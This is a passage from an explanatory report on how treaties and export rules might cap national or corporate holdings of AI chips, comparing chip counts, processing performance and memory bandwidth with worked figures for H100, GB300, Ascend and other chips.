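# Units for capping AI chip holdings: chip counts, processing performance and memory bandwidth

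## What a ceiling on AI chips is, and the numbers that describe a chip

A ceiling on AI chips is a legal limit on the total stock of AI chips that a country or company may hold. An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models, such as Google's TPUs or the graphics processors (GPUs) that the American company NVIDIA makes for data centres. In June 2025, for example, the AI company xAI's Colossus data centre held 150,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A ceiling on such a stock has to be stated in some unit, and because the three models differ in speed and memory, the unit determines how much of the allowance each chip uses up.

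Governments have mostly regulated individual chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes US controls that ban the export to China of any chip above a threshold for processing performance or memory bandwidth. Such a threshold does not limit how many weaker chips a buyer can collect. Limits on quantity are more recent. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which capped the total processing performance that companies could export to most countries. In May, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. A US rule of January 2026 ties the volume of certain chips that may go to China to the volume sold in the United States. Both rules apply to shipments, so they limit a country's holdings only if it has no other supply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute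 (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that would directly limit how much computing capacity anyone may hold outside monitored sites.

### The parts of a chip

Chip makers print many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon and cut the disc into pieces called dies. Customers buy a package, which holds one or more dies beside their memory. According to IFP, the H100 and the H200 each have one compute die, of the same design. Newer products often have more. The GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 has two, and the connection between them carries 10 terabytes a second, so programmers can treat the pair as one processor, according to NVIDIA's technical description. AMD, another American chip designer, puts eight compute dies in its MI325X. The Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, has two.

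Each die contains many processing units, which do the arithmetic. Most of the work in an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), so designers include units specialised for it. NVIDIA calls these tensor cores, AMD calls them matrix cores and Huawei calls them cube cores. The number of these cores is a poor guide to a chip's speed. The MI325X has 1,216 matrix cores, nearly twice the 640 tensor cores of the GB300's GPU, but does about half as many 16-bit operations a second.

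These units get the numbers they work on from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the package, close to the compute dies. An H100 has five stacks, and an H200 has six of a newer type. IFP describes the H200 as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100. The compute dies also contain much smaller memories called caches. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up a common AI calculation on Huawei's chips, lists 192 megabytes of shared cache and 64 gigabytes of HBM for each Ascend die. Published figures for a chip's memory refer to the HBM.

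Large models need many chips at once, so each package also has links to other chips. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes a second on an H100 and 1,800 on the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. *Chip Specifications*, a comparison list from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 450 and 900 for the same links because it counts traffic in one direction and NVIDIA counts both. NVLink joins H100s in groups of eight and GB300s in groups of 72. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Huawei system that connects 384 Ascend chips in a single fast network. A chip's figures for arithmetic speed and memory reflect neither the speed of these links nor the number of chips they connect.

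### Speed, bit length and memory

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is how many of these a chip can do each second. Chipmakers quote the figure in trillions (teraFLOP/s, or TFLOP/s) or in thousands of trillions (petaFLOP/s).

A chip's speed depends on bit length, the number of bits used to store each number in a calculation. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers carry less information, so the faster calculations usually contain more errors. The labels FP16, FP8 and FP4 stand for numbers of 16, 8 and 4 bits with a fractional part, while INT8 means 8-bit whole numbers. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, supports numbers as short as 8 bits, and its Blackwell generation supports numbers as short as 4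 bits. In December 2025, IFP reported that leading AI companies used 8 bits more commonly than 4 even on Blackwell chips, and that it knew of no flagship model trained in FP4.

Many of the speeds that makers advertise on data sheets assume sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Sparsity typically doubles the advertised speed, but it works only if the developer has first arranged the model so that zeros fall in a regular pattern. The speed without it is called the dense speed. A regulator who compared one chip's speed with sparsity to another chip's dense speed would typically overstate the first chip's relative speed by a factor of two.

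Memory capacity is how much data the memory in the package can hold, in gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights) takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model is too big for one chip at 16 bits but fits at 8 bits, with little room to spare. Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can move each second between that memory and its processing units, in terabytes per second. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to read its entire memory about 42 times a second.

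### Training a model and running it

Training develops a model by running a very large body of text or other data through it while the chips repeatedly adjust its parameters. For the most advanced models, McGuire notes, this means gathering enormous numbers of chips and using them all at the same time for a long time. Inference is running the finished model. A user sends a request, and the chips calculate a reply from parameters that no longer change. Unlike a training run, which ends, inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. It consists of mostly separate requests that a company can spread over many groups of chips.

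IFP's rule of thumb is that arithmetic speed usually limits training and memory bandwidth usually limits inference, because a chip writing a reply spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. McGuire differs slightly, saying that training requires both high processing performance and high bandwidth, and that bandwidth is often the more important of the two for inference.

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the user's whole input, and arithmetic speed is again the usual limit. In the second, called decode, they produce the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and bandwidth matters most. Zuo and colleagues measured 6,688 tokens a second per Ascend chip in prefill and 1,943 in decode with DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model.

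The same chip can do either job, and an owner can switch it from one to the other, but designs tend to suit one better than the other. NVIDIA made the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay under US export thresholds. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory and more bandwidth.

### Published specifications of seven chips

The table gives peak speeds without sparsity, in TFLOP/s, for one package. The H100, H200 and B200 are the versions made for NVIDIA's eight-chip server boards, which for the H100 and H200 are called SXM versions. The H20 seems to have no public data sheet. A would-be buyer (user 12150073) asked for one on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, and was told to try the sales team. The H20's figures therefore come from a trade-press article, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2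 2024*.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | NVIDIA, SemiAnalysis |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 | NVIDIA, SemiAnalysis |
| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 96 | 4.0 | TweakTown; 8-bit speed also IFP |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8 | Speeds: NVIDIA; memory: NVIDIA |
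| NVIDIA GB300 (one GPU) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 | 8 | NVIDIA, SemiAnalysis |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 2,615 | none | 256 | 6 | AMD, SemiAnalysis |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 | about 1,500 | none | 128 | 3.2 | Speeds: calculated from Zuo and colleagues; memory: *AMLA* |

The H100 and H200 rows are the most reliable. NVIDIA's pages list speeds with sparsity, which are twice the dense speeds, and SemiAnalysis lists the dense speeds directly. NVIDIA's current page supersedes an early data sheet, NVIDIA (2024), which has rounder numbers for the H100 (2,000 and 4,000 TFLOP/s with sparsity, and 3 terabytes per second). The name "H100" also covers more than one product. The H100 NVL, a card for ordinary servers, has 94 gigabytes of memory and 3.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth. That is more bandwidth than the SXM version has, but the NVL is about 16 per cent slower at arithmetic.

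IFP uses the same 8-bit speed for the H20 as TweakTown. IFP's summary puts the H200 at "almost 6x" the H20, but its figures give a ratio of 6.7, which fits McGuire's "over six times" better.

NVIDIA publishes B200 figures as totals for eight chips, and the table divides them by eight. The company's general description of Blackwell gives higher figures, 10,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits and 192 gigabytes of memory. The higher speed matches the GB200, a version for 72-chip racks, which SemiAnalysis lists at 10,000 TFLOP/s and 186 gigabytes. Lenovo Press, which belongs to a company that sells B200 servers, lists the B200's bandwidth as 7.7 terabytes per second, about 4 per cent below the 8 implied by NVIDIA's total.

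NVIDIA sells the GB300 as a rack of 72 GPUs, made up of 36 "superchips" that each combine one ordinary processor with two GPUs, so "a GB300" could mean one GPU or two. The table's figures are for one GPU. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU in its text, but its total of 20 terabytes for the rack works out to 278 gigabytes per GPU, which matches SemiAnalysis's figure. For the other chips here, halving the advertised speed gives the speed without sparsity. This doesn't work for the GB300 at 4 bits, because sparsity raises its speed only from 15,000 to 20,000 TFLOP/s. The 8-bit figure applies only to FP8, since NVIDIA rates the rack's speed on 8-bit whole numbers at a thirtieth of its FP8 speed.

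The speeds of the Ascend 910C are the least certain. Huawei's engineers write only of the "Ascend 910", but McGuire identifies the chip in their 384-chip system as the 910C. Zuo and colleagues report 4.45 tokens a second in prefill for each TFLOP/s of the chip's speed. Dividing 6,688 tokens a second by 4.45 gives about 1,500 TFLOP/s, and their decode figures give the same result. The 16-bit speed in the table is half of that, because the other six chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. IFP's estimate that the H200 is about 32 per cent faster is consistent with these figures. McGuire puts the 910C at 80 per cent of the H200's processing performance, which would mean nearly 800 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The Ascend's 8-bit speed is for whole numbers, as the chip has no built-in support for FP8. The chip may also fall further short of its peak speed than NVIDIA's chips do. McGuire cites a finding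 by researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100.

NVIDIA has since moved to a newer generation, Rubin. Its preliminary dense figures for one Rubin GPU are 4,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 17,500 at 8 bits and 35,000 at 4 bits, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

### Four candidate units

The simplest unit is the chip count, the number of AI chips of any model in the stock. US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The stock's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' ratings. A ceiling can also be set in H100-equivalents, the stock's total performance divided by that of one H100. A memory ceiling can use either the chips' total bandwidth, in terabytes per second,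 or their total memory capacity, in gigabytes.

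## Deciding what the ceiling should limit

Two stocks of chips can rank differently depending on the unit used to measure them. If one country holds 100,000 H100s and another holds 100,000 H20s, their chip counts are equal. The second country has only 15 per cent of the first's processing performance, but 119 per cent of its memory bandwidth. The comparison that matters depends on the ceiling's purpose, which might be to limit the largest model anyone can train, to limit how many AI systems can run at once, or to keep one party's total below another's.

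### Three purposes and the quantities behind them

Regulators usually measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of FLOP it takes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that this is currently the best measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so potentially more dangerous. A stock of chips has a speed, and the amount of training compute it can supply depends on how long it runs. Heim and Koessler give the example of an A100, an older NVIDIA chip that does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In a week at full speed it does 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and in two weeks twice that.

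A ceiling meant to limit training should therefore limit arithmetic speed, and its drafters have to decide how long a training run they are worried about. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the example of a cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s, which would allow 5 H100s or 16 A100s. A cap of 16 chips would allow 16 of either, although the H100s are about three times as fast. Memory matters for training too, but less than operations per second, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft treaty.

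Memory bandwidth is usually the better guide to a chip's capacity for running AI systems. An H100 that holds a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter can read the whole model from memory about 48 times a second. Ordinary decoding requires one read per new token, so the chip can generate at most about 48 tokens a second for a single reply, however fast its arithmetic. It can work on several users' replies during the same read, but each user's text takes up some of its memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses total bandwidth as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. It estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equivalent to about 21 million H100s.

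Any hardware unit is only a rough proxy for the number of running systems because the work varies so much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates the capacity of the world's chips at the end of 2025 at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. This 40-fold range comes from varying the length of the requests while holding the chips and the type of model constant. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) similarly finds that the balance of arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity that AI agents need varies substantially with the model and the task.

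Arithmetic speed can still be a worse guide than bandwidth to how many AI agents a country's chips can run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. A country under a fixed ceiling on 8-bit speed that modernised its chips in step with the rest of the world could have run roughly 1.8 times as many agents at the end of the year as at the start.

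Drafters can also set separate limits on training and running AI models. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Aguirre proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running.

Keeping one party below another is a different aim, because it concerns a ratio. If the parties fear that a rival will train a better model, they should compare arithmetic speed, and if they fear that it will run more AI workers or more cyberattacks, they should compare bandwidth. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for settling on a single quantity. It limited warships by displacement, the weight of water that a ship pushes aside, and Scher and colleagues note that it required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large ships.

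A ratio also requires a good estimate of both totals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of treaty proposals, uses Epoch AI data covering 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. There could be as many of these as there are in China's recorded stock, in which case the choice of unit would be a minor source of error.

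### From a training limit to a number of chips

Drafters who know how large a training run they want to prevent can work out a ceiling with one formula:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses the same formula to estimate training compute and gives a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Chips run below peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. The formula has to use the peak speed for the bit length used in training.

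MIRI's draft treaty illustrates the formula. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every kind of thinking. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires prior approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Owners must also put any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor its use. Smaller groups can stay outside these facilities, so setting the threshold required asking what someone could train on 16 H100s without an inspector present.

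MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation, which it calls realistic but optimistic. At that utilisation, sixteen chips rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second each do 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They would take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP, the level where monitoring should begin. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take them 731 days, or two years. The paper says that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected.

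The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions, as the same formula shows for other cases:

| Chips | Bit length | Utilisation | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (MIRI's case) | 8 | 50% | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 16 H100s | 16 | 50% | 15 days | 4 years |
| 16 H100s | 8 | 20% | 18 days | 5 years |
| 8 H100s | 8 | 50% | 15 days | 4 years |
| 64 H100s | 8 | 50% | 1.8 days | 6 months |
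| 10,000 H100s | 8 | 50% | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 7 B200s | 4 | 50% | 3.7 days | 1 year |

The 8-bit assumption fits the way the draft counts FLOP, which treats an operation on short numbers as a full operation. Developers who switch from 16 bits to 8 therefore reach the limit in half the time. In the last row, seven B200s fall just inside the limit of 16 H100-equivalents because the draft defines that unit by 16-bit speed, but with 4-bit training they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year instead of two. In late 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no flagship model trained that way, so assuming 8 bits was reasonable at the time, though it may not remain so.

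### Why MIRI chose 16

Besides considering training time, Scher and colleagues wanted the limit to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. Someone who kept a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

Another reason not to set the limit lower was that small groups of chips are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view from the physical evidence. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can detect. One with 100 fits in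 a 12-metre container and looks like any building with ordinary air conditioning. They warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide the site.

Inspectors therefore can't find many of the chips that the treaty needs them to find. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run in little more than a day. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably, but still suggests that the limit might have to fall to 8.

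One commenter on the proposal argued that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need 1,981 years to complete one, assuming each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly its 16-bit speed) at 50 per cent utilisation. Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the commenter thought a limit that made them take about 50 years would be enough. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would cut the 1,981 years to 198, and four times as many chips would cut that to 50, so the limit could be 64 H100s.

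A member of MIRI's team replied that the calculation should use 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. By the commenter's reasoning, the limit would then be about 32. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how large a training run to prevent, since 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. MIRI chose the lower figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and MIRI prefers to stay well below the frontier.

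The allowance for better algorithms is also open to question. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year, which would make a tenfold improvement take about two years. Their draft would ban much of the research behind that trend. A limit on chips alone would not stop it. Barnett found that a cap of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of 36 innovations used in two leading open models.

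### From a cluster to a national stock

The figure of 16 applies to groups of chips outside monitored facilities. MIRI's draft sets no ceiling on a country's total, so a country could hold millions of chips under inspection. The closest it comes to a national limit is a clause that would let the treaty's governing council cap annual chip production, so that no country could stockpile enough chips to build superintelligence soon after withdrawing.

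The formula also works for a national stock. One million H100s have half as much computing power as the TPUs that the chip company Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count. If a country with that many H100s used them all for one 100-day training run at 40 per cent utilisation, they would together do 3.96 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Over the run's 8.64 million seconds, that comes to 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 8 bits, the total would be 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These totals are about 7 and 14 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the commenter's example.

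Drafters would normally start from the training limit and calculate the number of chips. With Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and the same 100 days and 40 per cent, the ceiling would be about 290,000 H100s for 16-bit training and 146,000 for 8-bit. But a country could train for longer. The Joint Research Centre's study reports that leading runs usually last two to four months and cites a view that they are unlikely ever to exceed a year. To keep a year-long 8-bit run within the limit, the ceiling would have to be about 40,000 H100s. If a treaty stated only the final number and not the choices behind it, the parties would have no agreed basis for revising it.

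A national ceiling is also a loose limit on training. Most countries would use many of their chips for inference or divide them among competing companies, but whoever sets the ceiling must assume that a government could gather them all for one run. The ceiling cannot enforce a training limit as strict as MIRI's, because a million H100s at 8 bits and 40 per cent utilisation would do 10²⁴ FLOP in 21 minutes. Only supervision of how owners use the chips could enforce that limit, which is why MIRI relies on monitored facilities.

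MIRI's method can also be applied to national stocks. MIRI measured chips by speed, started from the training run it wanted to prevent, and assumed a fast number format and fairly high utilisation. Its limit, equivalent to 16 H100s, and its concern for hobbyists do not apply to national stocks. Small hidden clusters also matter less at that scale, because a thousand undeclared H100s would be more than 60 times MIRI's limit but only 0.1 per cent of a stock of a million.

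### What makes a good unit

Heim and Koessler list the features that make training compute useful to regulators. For instance, it tracks risk, is cheap to measure, is hard to circumvent and can be checked by outsiders. They were writing about limits on individual models, but much of the list also applies to stocks of chips.

Above all, a unit should track what the ceiling is meant to limit, such as training or inference. If one stock has twice the rated capacity of another (its total in the chosen unit), it should have about twice the useful capacity for that activity. For the 100,000 H20s at the start of this section, chip count fails this test for training, and arithmetic speed fails it for inference.

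Inspectors from the other side also have to be able to check the figures, which is a reason to leave utilisation out of the unit, even though it affects how much training a stock of chips can do. Utilisation depends on the owner's software and on the job, and an owner could make it look low during an inspection. Peak speed is a property of the chip that outsiders can look up or test.

The unit should be one for which a chipmaker can't redesign a chip to cut its rating sharply without making it much less useful. NVIDIA's H20 shows the danger, since it stays under the US thresholds but is still attractive for inference.

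A treaty may be in force for decades, so the unit's definition has to work for several generations of chips, including ones that use number formats not yet invented. The parties can change the ceiling without changing the unit. For example, they can lower it if better algorithms make a given amount of training more dangerous.

Finally, the unit should be simple to state, so that two parties who add up the same stock get the same answer. A workable definition has to specify the chip version, the bit length and how sparsity is treated, so "one H100" is not precise enough.

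The criteria for choosing a unit can conflict. A chip count is the simplest unit and probably the easiest to check, but it is a poor measure of capacity for training and inference. A measured score on real AI tasks might be the best measure, but the parties would have to agree on the tasks and repeat the measurements as models changed. Heim and Koessler faced a similar choice between training compute and direct estimates of a model's risk. They recommended training compute as a first filter because regulators can measure it easily and early, and left finer judgements to later evaluations of the models.

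## Counting chips one by one

The simplest cap a treaty could set is a limit on the number of AI chips each party may hold, such as 100,000. To check compliance, officials would count all of a party's AI chips, regardless of model, and compare the total with the limit. They would not need to know how fast the chips are.

A chip count is easy to agree on because it doesn't depend on performance. Outsiders have to estimate the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C from indirect evidence, but they don't need to know it to count the chips. The parties also avoid arguing about bit lengths and sparsity. Data-centre chips have serial numbers that inspectors can compare with a declared list, and they often come in regular groups. NVIDIA's GB300 racks hold 72 GPUs each, for example, so 35,000 GPUs fill about 486 racks. Export licences already state quantities of chips. The public can easily understand "100,000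 chips", but few people would understand the same stock of H100s expressed as an aggregate TPP of 1.6 billion.

### Limits that governments have stated in chips

Since late 2025, the United States has set several export limits as chip counts. They apply to purchases, not holdings, but they show how officials word a chip limit and what can happen to it.

In November 2025 the US government approved sales to two state-backed AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) interpreted this as the computing power of 35,000 GB300s. On that reading the limit is on performance, although it is worded as a chip count. The statement gives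 no method for converting other chips into GB300s. A company that bought only AMD's MI325X could have about 67,000 if the conversion used 16-bit speed, but only 47,000 if it used memory bandwidth.

G42's limit lasted about eight months. In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave the UAE the same status as European countries, South Korea and India, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian report based on one in the Wall Street Journal. G42 could then buy freely from NVIDIA, AMD and others for at least nine months.

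On the day of the announcement, Humain said that it intended to buy 600,000 NVIDIA chips, according to the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder. That is 17 times the limit its approval set. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Humain was planning to add about 27,000 GPUs, starting with the GB300's generation and moving to Rubin in 2027. If the 2025 limit covers those purchases, the missing conversion method matters a good deal, because a Rubin GPU is equivalent to 1.6 GB300s by 16-bit speed and 3.5 by 8-bit speed.

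The proposed limit for China was closer to a plain count. Hawkins and King reported in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* (Bloomberg, March 2026) that US officials were discussing a cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese firm. AMD's MI325 chips would count towards the same cap. Officials had earlier set an upper bound of one million chips for the whole country. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told NVIDIA privately that they wanted more than twice the proposed cap.

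The licences seem to have included the cap. In May, the research firm TrendForce (2026), citing Reuters, reported that around ten Chinese buyers had been approved for up to 75,000 chips each. According to licence records released in November in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the government had approved more than 879,000.

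A limit per company also needs a definition of a company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 NVIDIA chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips each for a wholly owned subsidiary of ByteDance and one of Tencent. ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries, therefore had permission for 150,000 chips each, twice the cap that Hawkins and King had described. Officials may have dropped the plan to count both makers' chips together, or applied the cap to each legal entity separately.

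Few of these chips were shipped. The records, dated 11 May, mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. It gives each company's allowance as up to 100,000 chips, which does not match the licence records. By November NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, so it is unlikely that any firm has reached 75,000.

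A deal with Qatar followed in the same month. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives its size as tens of billions of dollars of semiconductors. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) puts it at 300,000 advanced chips, of which up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar. The approval runs through 2028, according to *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a summary of press coverage by the software company iFynx. If a chip of any model counts as one, Qatar has a reason to wait for Nvidia's more powerful Rubin chips.

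### What one chip is

A limit on the number of chips needs a rule for what counts as one chip, and the industry's usage is inconsistent. In March 2025 NVIDIA announced a rack of Rubin chips under the name NVL144, after the 144 GPU dies in it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had been wrong to call a two-die Blackwell package one GPU. By January 2026 NVIDIA had gone back to counting packages and renamed the rack NVL72. Under a ceiling of 100,000 chips, a country with 1,000 of these racks would comply if packages were counted, with 72,000 chips, but would exceed the ceiling by 44,000 if dies were counted.

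The Gulf approvals have a similar problem, because 35,000 GB300s could be 35,000 single GPUs or 35,000 two-GPU superchips, which would contain 140,000 dies. Business Recorder valued 35,000 at about $1 billion, or roughly $29,000 each. That price fits one GPU better than two, though the newspaper adds that prices vary.

Counting dies would at least tie the ceiling to a unit with a maximum size. The machines that print advanced circuits can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and the H100's die, at 814, is close to that limit. But chip designers divide their silicon into dies differently. The table applies a ceiling of 100,000 compute dies to four chips.

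| Chip | Compute dies per package | Packages allowed | Combined 16-bit speed (million TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 100,000 | 98.9 |
| NVIDIA GB300 (one GPU) | 2 | 50,000 | 125 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 50,000 | about 37.5 |
| AMD MI325X | 8 | 12,500 | 16.3 |

If a cap counted each die as a chip, a buyer who filled it with MI325Xs would end up with a sixth of the total speed of a buyer who filled it with H100s, although one MI325X is faster than one H100. The only reason is that AMD builds its processors from many small dies. No buyer near the cap would choose AMD, and AMD would have a strong incentive to redesign its processors.

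Counting packages avoids this, but manufacturers can put more dies in each package. When NVIDIA announced the Rubin rack, it also announced plans for a successor, Rubin Ultra, with four dies in each package. A similar problem arose in arms control. SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 but did not limit warheads. Both sides went on to fit several warheads to each missile.

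The extreme case is the American company Cerebras, which makes one processor out of nearly a whole wafer (an uncut disc of silicon). Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of an H100's die. Cerebras leaves its 84 die-sized areas joined together, so a literal reader would call it one die and one chip. Cerebras advertises 125,000 TFLOP/s, which is 63 times the 16-bit speed that NVIDIA advertises for an H100 with sparsity. The two companies' hardware skips zeros in different ways, so the real gap may be much smaller. Wafer-sized chips still matter to a drafter, because ServerNews names Cerebras among the suppliers from which G42 expects deliveries.

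Packages are probably a better unit to count than dies. Inspectors can count packages board by board, but to count dies they would have to remove the cooling hardware or trust the maker's description. The treaty would also need a list of how many chips each unusual product counts as, perhaps several dozen for a WSE-3. To agree on that number, the parties would have to compare the wafer's capacity with that of an ordinary chip, and a count was attractive partly because it avoided such comparisons.

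### A weak chip uses up as much as a strong one

Suppose the parties agree to count packages and set the ceiling at 100,000. The table shows what a country could have if it reached the ceiling using only one chip model. The last column applies the training formula from the previous section to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| 100,000 of | 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (TB) | Days to do 10²⁷ FLOP |
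|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 400,000 | 9,600 | 978 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 335,000 | 8,000 | 146 |
| NVIDIA GB300 (one GPU) | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 800,000 | 27,800 | 58 |

All three countries comply with the cap, but one would need more than two and a half years for a training run that another could finish in two months. The gap is much smaller for running models (inference), which depends more on memory bandwidth, because the GB300s have 17 times the arithmetic speed of the H20s but only twice the bandwidth. A chip count is therefore a poor limit on training and a somewhat better one on inference, at least for these three chips.

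A ceiling on chip counts would probably lead owners to retire working chips early. Without a ceiling, a company would normally add new chips and keep its old ones for as long as they earned more than they cost to run. But a company with 100,000 H100s under a ceiling of 100,000 can add a GB300 only by giving up an H100. Each swap raises its total 16-bit speed by 1,511 TFLOP/s and leaves the count unchanged. Replacing 40,000 chips would make the whole stock 61 per cent faster, and replacing all of them would make it two and a half times as fast. A company that replaced a full stock of H20s would make it nearly 17 times as fast. The gain grows with each new generation of chips. Owners could sell the retired chips to anyone who still had room under a ceiling or had no ceiling at all.

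Equal chip counts can also allow unequal processing performance. If one party can buy GB300s and the other can get only the Ascend 910C, and each holds 100,000 chips, the second has about 30 per cent of the first's 16-bit speed. The second party would have good reason to reject equal caps or to demand a higher one for itself.

American officials avoided part of this problem by naming the chip. 75,000 H200s have about the same total 16-bit speed as 500,000 H20s, so "75,000 chips" would have meant little without the chip model. Treaty drafters who want to keep a simple count could do something similar in two obvious ways.

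### Counting only chips above a floor

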